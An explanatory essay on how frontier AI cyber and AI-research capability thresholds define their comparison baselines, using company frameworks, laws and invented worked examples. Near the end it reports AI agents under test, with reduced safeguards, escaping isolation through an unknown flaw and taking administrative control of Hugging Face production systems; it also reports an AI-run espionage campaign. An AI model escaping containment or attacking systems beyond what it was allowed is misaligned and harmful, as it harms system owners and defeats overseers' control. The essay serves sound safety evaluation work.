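# Choosing a baseline for autonomous AI capability: human experts, teams or existing automated tools

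## What an autonomy threshold is measured against

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which an AI system's developer, or a government, must add safeguards or stop. Such thresholds appear in frontier AI safety frameworks, which set out how companies will handle severe risks from their most advanced models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, covers twelve companies with such frameworks, nine of which use capability thresholds. The thresholds usually concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. A red line is a capability threshold that a developer must not cross, or must not cross without the strictest safeguards.

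Instead of capability, companies could base thresholds on the computing power used to train a model, or on the estimated probability and size of the harm. The Frontier Model Forum compared these options on behalf of its members, who are large AI developers, in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Computing power is easy to measure, but more of it does not always mean more danger. Risk estimates address the danger itself, but are hard to make reliably. Most frameworks have settled on capability as a compromise for cyber risk.

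Reaching a threshold can change how a company develops and deploys a model. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its framework. The company paused Astra work that fell short of stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and planned to have government agencies and independent organisations evaluate the model before deployment. On 1 September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had met the threshold. It said that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them "without a person guiding each step".

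If an AI system solves 13 of 20 problems on a test, whether that is alarming depends on how many a competent attacker, or a program that anyone can download, would have solved.

### Uplift and autonomy

Most cyber thresholds are either uplift thresholds or autonomy thresholds. An uplift threshold is based on how much better a person does with the AI system than without it. An autonomy threshold is based on what the system can do without a person guiding each step. California's Senate Bill 53, a frontier AI law that METR excerpts, covers both uplift and autonomy. It includes expert-level help with weapons such as biological ones, and cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

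An uplift threshold brings its own comparison with it. Researchers recruit people of a stated skill, give a random half of them access to the AI system, leave the other half with a search engine or whatever they would normally use, and set everyone the same task. The uplift is a subtraction:

*uplift = score of people with the AI system − score of similar people without it*

A randomized controlled trial assigns access to an AI system by chance, so the groups with and without access should be alike on average in talent, schooling and persistence. Any difference in their average results should therefore be due to the system, and the control group serves as the baseline. The design is hard to carry out well. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists hazards that include control group members secretly using a model and models changing partway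 through the study.

When no person is involved, the first term of the subtraction becomes the score of the AI system working alone. The second term was the score of a similar person without AI, but there is no longer a person to measure. An evaluator might enter zero, since nothing gets done without either a person or an AI system. The uplift then equals the raw score, and a model exceeds the baseline by solving a single beginner's exercise.

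An evaluator might use the person who typed the instruction as the baseline. Suppose an AI system solves 12 of 20 problems after a single sentence of instruction. The uplift is 12 if the sentence came from an office worker who could have solved none of them, but minus 3 if it came from a specialist who could have solved 15. The AI system did the same work in both cases, and the uplift differs only because of a person who did none of it. The evaluator therefore needs a comparator from outside the experiment.

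Some uplift thresholds also need an outside comparator. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) defines uplift as raising an attacker to a higher tier, for instance from a data analyst to someone with a year or more of security work. Applying that definition requires knowing how the higher tier scores unaided. The template does not cover AI systems that act on their own, which it treats as still speculative.

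*BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on automated cyber defence, describes two recent cases. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, an AI system did 80–90% of the work against about thirty targets, and human operators stepped in at only four to six decision points. In principle, one could still compare how those operators did with AI to how they would have done without it. In July 2026, AI agents under evaluation broke into production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and ran the intrusion from start to finish. The same comparison can't be made there because there was no human attacker.

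A threshold that names a feat for the AI system to perform still implies a comparator. If the feat is breaking into a hardened target, meaning a system that is patched and configured to resist skilled attackers, its difficulty depends on which attackers count as skilled. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report on protecting AI companies' research secrets, grades security in five levels and defines each by the attackers it can probably stop. Breaking into a network that can stop only hobbyists is a much smaller feat than breaking into one that can stop a foreign intelligence service. Starting from a definite account of who attacks what would be almost enough to determine the comparator, but according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), industry thresholds typically aren't based on such an account.

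### The five parts of a baseline

A baseline has five parts: comparator, task, conditions, score and date. "As good as a professional" is an incomplete baseline because it specifies the comparator but not the task, the equipment or the scoring method.

The comparator is the person, group or tool whose performance evaluators compare with the AI system's. The right choice depends on what the evaluators want to know. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which concerns general intelligence, recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample would be nearly useless for a cyber threshold, because most adults cannot break into computer systems, and a model could outperform them all while posing no threat to a competently run network.

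The task is the work that both the model and the baseline do. Evaluators usually test stand-ins for the harm rather than the harm itself, such as exercises in finding flaws in code. Goemans and colleagues call these proxy tasks. A model may match a professional on those exercises and still fall well short on a whole attack.

The conditions of a baseline cover time, money, tools, information given beforehand and, increasingly, AI assistance. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build AI agents, states its conditions explicitly. Two people attempted each task with a soft limit of four hours, and their work was graded in the same way as the AI system's. They could use an AI coding assistant, so treating their results as a baseline for unaided people would be misleading. Many capability thresholds don't specify whether the people in the baseline can use AI, as *Principles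 and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes. Even Goemans and colleagues give their attackers commercial AI models in the definitions but only internet search in the baseline test they propose.

The score is the figure that evaluators take from the comparator's results. When the comparator is a group of people, evaluators can use the median result, the best result, or the pooled result, which counts a problem as solved if anyone in the group solved it. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risk, developers should report the statistical uncertainty of a human baseline and justify summarizing the human results with anything other than the mean or the measure they use for the model.

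The date is when someone measured the comparator. It matters because people acquire better tools, defenders patch their systems, and an attack that is advanced one year may be routine defensive practice a few years later. Some thresholds specify a date, which keeps the baseline fixed. Without one, the baseline changes over time without anyone deciding to change it.

Changing one part of a baseline can change whether a model meets the threshold, as in this invented example. A developer has promised stronger safeguards once its model "performs at least as well as a security professional". Evaluators give 20 problems to five professionals with five years' experience each, who work separately for eight hours with their usual tools. Individually, they solve 6, 9, 10, 12 and 15 problems. Together they solve 18 different problems, and none of them solves the other two. With the same tools and time,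 the model solves 13.

| Score taken from the professionals | Professionals | Model | Threshold reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 10 | 13 | Yes |
| Best | 15 | 13 | No |
| Pooled | 18 | 13 | No |

Every row has the same people, problems, conditions and date. If the developer uses the median, it must put the safeguards in place now, but if it uses the best result, it may carry on as before and truthfully report that human professionals still outperform its model. The promise's wording favours the median, since "a security professional" suggests an ordinary one, but the developer could have avoided the dispute by specifying in advance which score it would use.

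### Four comparators

Assessments of autonomous capability repeatedly use four comparators, three of them human. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use a scale, first published by RAND in 2024, that describes attacks by the people, time and money behind them. This gives the human comparators a rough size. The scale grades operations rather than organisations, so a capable group's low-priority, untargeted attempt is graded lower than its best work would be.

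An individual professional is one person who does the work for a living, at a stated level of experience. The nearest level on the RAND scale is one broadly capable person who works for several weeks with up to $10,000 and some infrastructure of their own, but no prior access to the target. A threshold should state the level of experience because "professional" covers a wide range. Goemans and colleagues distinguish apprentices, with one to three years of experience, from practitioners, with three to ten, and rank experts above both. For thresholds on AI research and development, the equivalent is a single researcher or engineer.

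An organised team, such as a red team hired to attack its client's systems, is several professionals who divide one task. RAND describes this level as ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to $1 million and major infrastructure already in place. Many well-known criminal groups operate at this level. RAND also includes disgruntled employees, because stopping them costs about as much. They have much less expertise and money but already have access, so the level is an imperfect guide to what a team can do. A team also differs from the pooled score in the example above, because five people who work apart never hand over a half-finished job or notice that one person's discovery solves another's problem.

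A state unit is a government's offensive cyber organisation, with more staff, money, intelligence and time than a private team. RAND distinguishes two sizes of operation. A standard one takes about 100 people, a year and up to $10 million, with state help such as legal cover and the interception of communications. The most capable countries can run more than 100 of these a year. A top-priority operation takes about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion, which is 100,000 times the lone professional's budget. "Expert human performance" could refer to the lone professional or to the top-priority operation. Some of a state unit's strength also comes from recruiting informants and getting into buildings, which a test leaves out if it gives an AI system only a network connection.

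Existing automated tools find or exploit flaws without a frontier AI model. Scanners check systems for known flaws, exploit frameworks package ready-made attacks, and fuzzers feed a program malformed input until it fails. Evaluators who compare an AI system only with people may attribute to AI a danger that ordinary software already poses. The Morris worm of 1988 and the NotPetya malware of 2017, which the Frontier Model Forum cites as precedents for catastrophic attacks, both spread from machine to machine without anyone directing each step. Goemans and colleagues include existing tools as a comparison in their proposed test, which increases in difficulty from flaws with a known description, to flaws that existing tools can find, to flaws that those tools cannot find.

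### Test formats

Evaluators need a task that both the AI system and the chosen comparator can attempt. In cybersecurity the simplest is a capture-the-flag, a contest or test in which the contestant proves they have solved a security problem by finding a hidden string of characters, the flag. A computer can grade the result by checking the string. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the contestant knows exactly what to look for, which a real attacker may not, and that a model may have seen published solutions in its training data. It also notes that developers use different scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools and memory, which makes it hard to compare one company's score with another's.

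A cyber range is a simulated network on which a person or an AI system can safely try a whole attack. The attacker has to get in, move between machines, gain higher privileges and reach the objective, which is much closer to what an autonomy threshold describes than solving a set of separate puzzles. Many ranges have no defenders, however, so an easily detected attack can succeed even if a security team would have stopped it in the first hour.

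In a penetration test on a live network, an organisation lets testers attack its real systems within agreed limits. Professionals already do this work, alone and in teams, which makes them a natural baseline. The network has real users, forgotten machines and sometimes security staff who respond. The test is hard to repeat fairly because the owner starts fixing problems once the first tester's report arrives, so the next tester faces a different network.

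The remaining format is a search for zero-days in real software. A zero-day is a software flaw that its maker does not yet know about, and nearly every company in the Frontier Model Forum's comparison treats the ability to discover them as a major sign of danger. A model cannot have memorised the answers, because nobody has found these flaws before. But nobody knows how many flaws remain in a large program either, so evaluators cannot say what share of them a model found, and have to count confirmed flaws and weigh their severity and cost. A fair human baseline is even harder to set, because it would include the experts who looked for a month and found nothing, and they seldom publish.

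## Finding the comparator in existing thresholds

Companies rarely write all five parts of a baseline into a threshold, so a reader usually has to infer the comparator from the wording. It helps to identify first who acts. If a person acts with the model's help, the comparator is the same person without the model. If the model acts alone, the reader can look for a comparative phrase such as "equivalent to" or "relative to". Where there is none, an adjective may imply the comparison. For example, calling an attack "sophisticated" implies a standard, and the reader has to work out whose standard it is.

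The words that define a threshold's baseline can be far from the threshold itself. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the baseline for cyber misuse is in a footnote to the threshold on biological and similar weapons. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), part of the baseline is in the criteria for choosing which risks to track. A risk must be "net new", meaning people could not already cause the same harm at the same scale and cost without frontier AI, using tools like those of 2021.

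Amazon's cyber threshold compares a person using the model with the same person using other public research or tools. In the wording that the Frontier Model Forum recorded in January 2026, a model reaches the threshold if it gives "material uplift" beyond "other publicly available research or tools" to "a moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate's grasp of offensive cyber work. The uplift must enable that actor to find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation. It is easy to mistake the actor's own skill for the comparator, but a model that only matched that skill might add little and stay below the threshold.

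### Which wording is in force

The Forum's table of cyber thresholds at six member companies is a convenient starting point, but some of it is out of date. OpenAI's entry still matches its April 2025 framework. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting that framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). But it still applied the 2025 thresholds in late October, when it released the model described in Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). Google DeepMind kept its cyber wording in version 3.1, published in April 2026.

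Anthropic's entry no longer matches its policy, which the company rewrote eleven days after the Forum's report came out. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. Anthropic covers cyber offence in a separate compliance framework, written to satisfy California law. OpenAI also has a second framework for legal purposes, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* warns that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. When a company announces that a model is below "the threshold", readers may need to check which document it means.

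The table below groups the cyber thresholds by what their key wording refers to. For Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, it uses the wording the Forum recorded in January 2026.

| Threshold | Deciding words | What they mention | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "a moderately skilled actor" | A person | The same person with public research and tools |
| Microsoft, High | "low-to-medium skilled actor" | A person | The same person without the model |
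| Microsoft, Critical | "low-skilled actor"; "well-resourced and expert actor"; "hardened targets" | People and a target | The same people without the model |
| OpenAI, High | "reasonably hardened targets" | A target | Attackers who fail against it |
| OpenAI, Critical | "hardened targets" | A target | Attackers who fail against it |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | "best-practice-protected corporate-scale environment" | A target | Attackers who fail against it |
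| Meta, Cyber 2 | "before defenders can find and patch them" | A target and its defenders | Defenders, on speed |
| Google DeepMind | "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Neither | A world without generative AI |
| Anthropic, until February 2026 | "sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" | Neither | Not stated |

The Forum sees an emerging consensus around two thresholds, "non-expert uplift" and "autonomous cyberattack". Its table supports the consensus on uplift better than the one on autonomy. Only OpenAI and Meta describe a model carrying out whole attacks alone. Anthropic's old wording listed automating attacks as an alternative to enhancing them, Amazon's describes a person using automation, and the Microsoft and Google DeepMind entries are about uplift. The Forum also concedes that "significant" uplift has no agreed meaning and that there is little agreement on best practice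 in security. So companies agree on which events to worry about, but much less on how capable a model must be before it counts as able to cause one.

### Thresholds that mention a person

In every cyber threshold that mentions a human attacker, the attacker is the model's user. Microsoft's Critical level is unusual in including an expert user with ample resources, since the Forum observes that most frameworks concentrate on people with little skill. But none of the six companies sets a cyber threshold at the performance of a professional working without the model.

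METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (August 2025), a template that developers can adapt, gives an example of such a threshold. A model reaches the cyber tier if it can autonomously carry out damaging attacks for no more than it would cost to hire human experts. To test this, the draft requires the model to solve, with 50% reliability, offensive challenges "that would take a median human expert eight hours". The draft specifies four of the five parts of a baseline, omitting only the date. The comparator is a median expert, the task is a set of offensive challenges, the conditions include a cost limit, and the score is a success rate on problems of a given length.

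The draft justifies the tier by pointing to attacks that currently need "teams of skilled human operators", but tests for it with problems that one person could finish in a working day. A model could pass the test and still be unable to replace the team. METR does not present the template as a recommendation, but a developer that copied the tier would also copy this mismatch. A reader who finds a comparator in a threshold should therefore check that the justification uses the same one.

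### Thresholds that mention neither a person nor a target

A model reaches Google DeepMind's cyber threshold if it provides enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. A footnote defines "additional" as relative to "a baseline without generative AI". The comparator is therefore everyone who might launch such an attack, with access to every tool except generative AI. Those tools include scanners and exploit frameworks, which an evaluator who looked only for a human comparator would miss.

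Evaluators cannot test that comparator directly. To apply the threshold, Google DeepMind has to estimate how many people would attempt attacks with and without the model, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do. A test against professionals can inform the estimated success rate, but it cannot determine the number of attempts or the amount of damage.

Anthropic's former threshold relied on adjectives. It referred to "sophisticated" attacks and gave "hard-to-detect network intrusions" as an example, but did not specify whose detection the model had to evade. An intrusion that a small firm would never notice may set off alarms at a bank within minutes.

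OpenAI's leaders have proposed a measure that relies even less on a comparator. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, based on perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, and a developer can calculate it without recruiting anyone. But it does not show where human ability lies, so whoever chose the limit would have to separately find out what models at that perplexity can do and how people compare. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning.

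### The attacker hidden in "hardened"

Whether a target counts as hardened depends on which attackers it has to resist, and OpenAI's thresholds do not specify them.

For "hardened" to be useful in a threshold, it has to draw a line between attackers who usually fail against a system and attackers who sometimes succeed. If one failed attacker were enough to make a system hardened, every laptop with a password would qualify, because a small child cannot get into it. If a hardened system had to resist every possible attacker, no model could ever reach the threshold, because breaking into a system would prove that it was not hardened.

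This can be put more exactly. Rank attackers from weakest to strongest, with a fixed time and budget for each, and let a target's *resistance* be the level of the strongest attackers who usually fail against it. Then:

*a target is hardened to level k if its resistance is at least k*

A model that breaks into such a target has done what attackers at level *k* usually cannot. Those attackers are the comparator, so a threshold that doesn't specify *k* has an incomplete baseline.

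Suppose a lone professional spends three weeks attacking a company's network and fails, then a ten-person team gets in after two months. A model later breaks into the same network. The network counts as a hardened target if the comparator *k* is the lone professional, but not if it is the team, which was able to get in. Two evaluators using different comparators could therefore disagree about whether the same test shows that the model reached the threshold.

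A single break-in does not show that the model is a better attacker overall. Attackers can't be ranked perfectly, and a model may succeed through persistence, for instance by reading every configuration file on a machine, where a person with more insight got bored. Success against many different targets is better evidence. For a model that qualifies by finding flaws, OpenAI's Critical threshold requires working zero-day exploits in "many" hardened systems.

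A network could also count as hardened because automated tools fail to break into it. If an evaluator builds a network that no scanner or exploit framework can get into, and never asks a person to attack it, they are using existing automated tools as the comparator without having decided to. This is a weak sense of "hardened", and it fits poorly with the word's ordinary meaning, since security staff harden systems mainly to keep out skilled people.

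OpenAI's explanations of its terms don't make clear how hardened a target must be at each level. The framework refers to "reasonably hardened" targets at High and "hardened" ones at Critical. In a post on cyber resilience, OpenAI described High as including exploits against "well-defended systems", and when it announced that Astra had reached Critical, it wrote of "well-protected systems". Those two phrases don't show which system is harder to attack. The levels differ in other ways, since Critical involves flaws of every severity or novel strategies for a whole attack, but the interpretation of these adjectives can still greatly affect what OpenAI must do. It must have safeguards in place before deploying a model at High, while at Critical it must stop further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

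Meta's second cyber threshold comes closest to stating its comparator, which is defenders. The model must discover and reliably exploit critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can find and patch them. Since defenders also use AI, the threshold becomes harder for the same model to reach whenever defenders get faster.

### Specifying a target by its controls

An evaluator could instead describe a target by its security controls, without reference to attackers. Meta already does some of this by giving "Fully patched, MFA-protected" as its example of a well-protected environment. MFA, or multi-factor authentication, requires something more than a password to log in. A fuller description might add separate network zones, monitoring on every machine and security staff on duty at night. Anyone could check the description item by item without hiring an attacker, and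 two laboratories could build the same cyber range from it and compare their models fairly.

A list of required controls works for defining a test, but it has trouble defining a danger. Suppose two companies have both installed every patch and require MFA, but an administrator at one of them keeps passwords in a shared document. Both have the same controls on the list, yet that company's network is far easier to break into. The evaluator can add rules about storing passwords, old accounts and so on, but the list has to stop somewhere. The natural place is where the attackers the evaluator is worried about could no longer get in through the remaining gaps, so choosing where to stop again requires a comparator.

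Full patching also doesn't show how hard a system's remaining flaws are to find. A fully patched system has every repair its software makers have made, but it may contain other flaws that would take an afternoon or a year to find, and the list of controls would be the same in either case. The best evidence that the remaining flaws are hard to find is that capable people have looked for them and found none.

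AI companies face the same choice when they decide how well to protect their models from theft, and they tend to describe the attackers rather than the controls. Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels but specifies that it means their goals, which describe whom the security should stop, and not the measures RAND lists for each level. It quotes RAND's caution that those measures "represent neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Anthropic has found a fixed list of controls "overly rigid" for future models and prefers arguments about which actors its security must withstand. Both companies are writing about defence, but their reasoning also applies to test targets, because controls are a means of stopping attackers.

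A list of controls can make a test repeatable, but it doesn't measure how much a model achieved by passing. An evaluator would do best to build the range from a list and then ask professionals of a stated level to attack it. Their results would give the level *k* that the word "hardened" doesn't specify.

### Thresholds on automating AI research

Thresholds for AI research and development are more explicit about the people AI is compared with. One likely reason is that AI companies employ those people. A developer knows what its researchers produce and cost, but has no such records for a criminal group. Google DeepMind, for example, may judge its research thresholds partly by its own progress in accelerating research, because it doesn't expect outsiders to put much more effort into such work than it does.

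Google DeepMind's automation threshold compares a model with an organised team. A model reaches the threshold when it can fully automate "the work of any team of researchers at Google" that focuses on improving AI capabilities, with "approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". "Any" could mean at least one team or every team. If Google had 40 such teams and a model could replace only three of them at comparable cost, it would reach the threshold on the first reading but not the second. The second reading is more natural, and it requires the model to be able to replace even the team that is hardest to automate.

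OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement appears to have an individual professional as its comparator. Compared with what OpenAI's researchers did in 2024, the model must help them as much as if each had a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. But the engineer never competes with the model. The threshold compares two kinds of help:

*output of researchers with the model ≥ output of the same researchers with a human assistant each*

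Suppose the researchers' output in 2024 was 100, and giving each of them an engineer as an assistant would have raised it to 140. A model reaches the threshold if it also raises output to 140, whether or not it could do an engineer's job. A model that makes clumsy mistakes but works all night might therefore reach the threshold even if a more capable model that researchers find awkward to use does not. OpenAI would also have to estimate the 140, since it is unlikely to hire an engineer for every researcher to measure it.

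OpenAI defines its Critical level in two alternative ways. One is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", but OpenAI doesn't specify whether the agent must surpass a typical scientist or the best one alive. The other uses the pace of progress in 2024 as the baseline instead of human ability. The model must cause a full model generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. If a generation took 20 weeks then, it would have to take four. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, because the acceleration has to happen before anyone can measure it.

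Anthropic has changed its comparator more than once. In March 2025 it divided its threshold for AI research into two levels, the lower of which was the ability to fully automate entry-level research work (Anthropic, 2026, version history). In February 2026 it determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower level, but added that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would have liked. It replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

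Under the July 2026 version, a model reaches the threshold if it can "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at competitive costs. The comparator has grown from a junior employee to a whole research staff. A model that could do everything a new recruit does, and nothing harder, would have crossed the 2025 threshold but would fall far short of this one. "Below the threshold" therefore means something very different in an August 2026 assessment than it did in January 2026. Anthropic gives a different reason for the rewrite, which is that one company cannot keep the risk low by itself if its competitors carry on without similar precautions.

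The cost conditions matter too. Anthropic defines competitive as "within a factor of 5". Suppose a group of researchers costs $10 million a year and an AI system can do all their work for $40 million. The system would meet Anthropic's cost condition but probably not Google DeepMind's, because four times the cost is hardly comparable. If computing prices fell, the same system could meet Google DeepMind's threshold without any change in the model.

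Anthropic's threshold also has an alternative that requires AI to progress at double the usual rate, making two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, they combine to a ninefold gain, and doubling the rate means a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times. Anthropic points out that this is a much stronger condition than doubling each researcher's productivity, because twice the effort doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

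Anthropic compares the rate of progress with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without such help. AI research tools might, for example, keep progress level when it would otherwise have slowed by half, perhaps because ideas were running out. Progress would then be twice as fast as without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic said in July that it would not consider the threshold crossed in such a case, because the trend might well continue without accelerating. It also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

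### Conduct that would be a crime if a human had committed it

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, frameworks like these have been a foundation for frontier AI laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both laws use a human comparator in their autonomy clauses. SB 53 covers cyberattacks without human oversight, as well as conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, has a similar clause for crimes that involve intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

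This imaginary human lets a court decide what sort of act a model carried out without having to decide whether a model can intend anything. The court needs this because criminal law applies to people, and a model cannot be guilty of theft. The imagined person does exactly what the model did, so the human is not a comparator for the model's performance. In a capability test, the human and the model each attempt the task and an evaluator compares how well they did.

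The skill an act requires also doesn't determine whether it is a crime. Someone who empties a bank account with a password from a sticky note has committed theft, and so has someone who does it with a zero-day that took a year to find. The clause treats a model that did either in the same way. A red team that breaks into a client's network with permission commits no crime, though the work may require extraordinary skill. A model that did the same job under the same contract would show a dangerous ability without engaging in the conduct the clause describes.

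A minimum amount of damage is a poor substitute for a minimum level of ability, because damage depends on the victim as well as the attacker. SB 53 covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An attacker with little skill might be able to cause that much harm with one carelessly exposed password at a company whose software runs in thousands of hospitals.

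Evaluators who need a skill level to compare against have to look for it in the developers' own documents. Anthropic explains that SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but leaves them flexibility in how they do it. If a developer's framework uses the word "hardened" without specifying against whom, evaluators cannot get the missing skill level from the hypothetical human in the statute.

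## Matching the baseline to the harm the threshold should prevent

When a threshold doesn't specify a comparator, evaluators can derive one from the harm the threshold is meant to prevent. They first describe who would attack what and how the attack would lead to damage. Then they identify who or what limits that harm today. That limit is the comparator, because an AI system that gets past it makes more harm possible.

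The step that limits how much harm attackers can do may not be the one that takes the most skill. Suppose a ransomware gang can break into 50 companies a month but has only enough negotiators to extort money from ten. An AI system that doubled the number of break-ins wouldn't help the gang extort more companies, but one that negotiated as well as a mediocre gang member could let it extort all 50. To find the limiting step, evaluators can imagine removing each obstacle in turn and ask whether more harm would follow.

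Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind apply similar reasoning in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They identified seven typical kinds of attack from more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They then used breach records and experts' estimates of what each phase of past attacks had cost to look for bottlenecks. For each bottleneck, they propose measuring how long an AI system takes compared with people or non-AI tools, how often it succeeds, and whether it can repeat the work across many targets.

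The Frontier Model Forum leaves open whether uplift should mean enabling a large population of novices or helping one attacker cause enormous harm. These are different routes to harm, so they need different comparators. The table adds two routes that may involve no malicious user.

| Route to harm | What limits it today | Comparator | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many cheap attacks on weak targets | The cost of each success | Existing automated tools, on cost per success | Attackers who will take any victim use the cheapest method |
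| One severe attack on a hardened target | The scarcity of groups able to do it | An organised team or a state unit | Matching such a group makes a rare ability more common |
| A model acting without authorisation | Containment, and people who notice when it fails | The defenders, and attackers of equal skill | Harm depends on whether anyone stops the model in time |
| Automated AI research | The pace of research staff and their experiments | A research team over a stated period | The danger comes from progress that outruns supervision |

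### Many cheap attacks on weak targets

In January and February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker used commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 FortiGate network security devices in over 55 countries. According to AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), the attacker was unsophisticated and relied on exposed management ports and weak passwords rather than flaws in the devices' software. Amazon's researchers, quoted in Security Boulevard's *Attacker Breached 600 FortiGate Appliances in AI-Assisted Campaign* (2026), judged that this scale would previously have required a much larger and more skilled team. When the attacker met stronger defences, they moved on to easier targets. A person ran the campaign, so it is evidence of uplift rather than autonomy, but an autonomous system could cause harm in the same way.

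To an attacker like this, one victim is as good as another. The useful measure is therefore:

*cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed*

The figures below are invented.

| Attacker | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing automated tool | $0.01 | 0.1% | $10 |
| AI system | $20 | 5% | $400 |
| Individual professional | $5,000 | 40% | $12,500 |

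The AI system succeeds an eighth as often as the professional, but each success costs about 31 times less. That cost advantage is less alarming because the tool is 40 times cheaper still. An attacker with $10,000 could expect 1,000 victims using the tool and only 25 using the AI system.

The tool's advantage lasts only while there are targets it can break into. A tool with a 0.1% success rate may work every time on one system in a thousand and never on the rest. If attackers can reach a million systems, such a tool compromises 1,000 of them for $10,000, and running it again achieves nothing. The AI system could compromise 50,000 for $20 million. Nearly all of those would be new victims, and the attacker would profit if each was worth more than $400.

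If the tool never succeeds on another type of target, but the AI system and the professional have the same costs and success rates as before, the professional becomes the cheapest existing way to succeed. The AI system then reduces the cost of a success from $12,500 to $400. Evaluators should therefore separate the targets that existing tools can break into from those they can't before choosing a comparator.

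Evaluators also need good evidence before claiming that a tool never succeeds. If it fails on all of *n* comparable targets, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 1,000 failures, that limit is 0.3%, so at a cent per attempt, each success could cost as little as $3.33. Showing that the tool costs more per success than the AI system's $400 would take about 120,000 failures with no successes. Those attempts would cost only $1,200, so evaluators should usually make them.

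Falling prices can also increase the danger. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.1 Terra costs $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. Tokens are the chunks of text a model processes. At those prices, a $20 attempt could involve reading ten million tokens and writing two million. OpenAI charges half as much for Terra as for its predecessor. If the price of the AI system in the example also halved, its cost per success would fall to $200 even if it solved the same problems as before.

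### One severe attack on a hardened target

Cost per success can mislead when an attacker wants one particular, well-defended target. Suppose an AI system succeeds against it in 0.1% of attempts at $20 each, while a team succeeds half the time at $1 million. The AI system costs $20,000 per success and the team $2 million. But the AI system would need 1,000 attempts on average, and the defenders might notice the tenth and close the way in. Its chance of succeeding within ten attempts is about 1%. For this kind of target, evaluators should compare the AI system's and the team's chances of succeeding before the defenders react.

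The baseline should be the least capable group that could today carry out the attack the threshold is meant to prevent. If a ten-person criminal team could do it, an AI system that matches such a team makes the attack available to many more people. If only a state unit could do it, a threshold based on the criminal team would be too low, because a system could meet it and still be unable to carry out the attack.

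State units are limited by restraint as well as ability. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that highly skilled, well-resourced attackers may pay more attention to international norms, although they could also do great harm. A government might be able to shut down another country's hospitals but refrain for fear of retaliation. An AI system with the same ability could let people with less to lose carry out that attack.

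Evaluators should also test the hardest stage of the attack separately. Rodriguez and colleagues note that finding a zero-day can take months of expert research. A model that finds the necessary flaw in a day but fails to complete the whole attack hasn't matched the team. It could still enable the attack for a group that has every other skill. This is a reason to have an uplift threshold alongside the autonomy threshold.

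### A model acting without authorisation

When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, it said that such a model needs safeguards against both misuse by malicious people and unauthorised actions by the model itself. The second danger also exists inside the company, before any customer has access. Containment limits it, together with the people and software that detect a failure and respond.

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face began during a test at OpenAI. The company was using ExploitGym to test how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could exploit software flaws. It had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability and had tried to isolate them from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident (2026), agents running on these models used an unknown software flaw to get online, starting on 8 July. They compromised parts of Hugging Face's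 production systems between 11 and 13 July. Within 13 hours of first running code on one machine there, they had administrative access across several clusters of machines.

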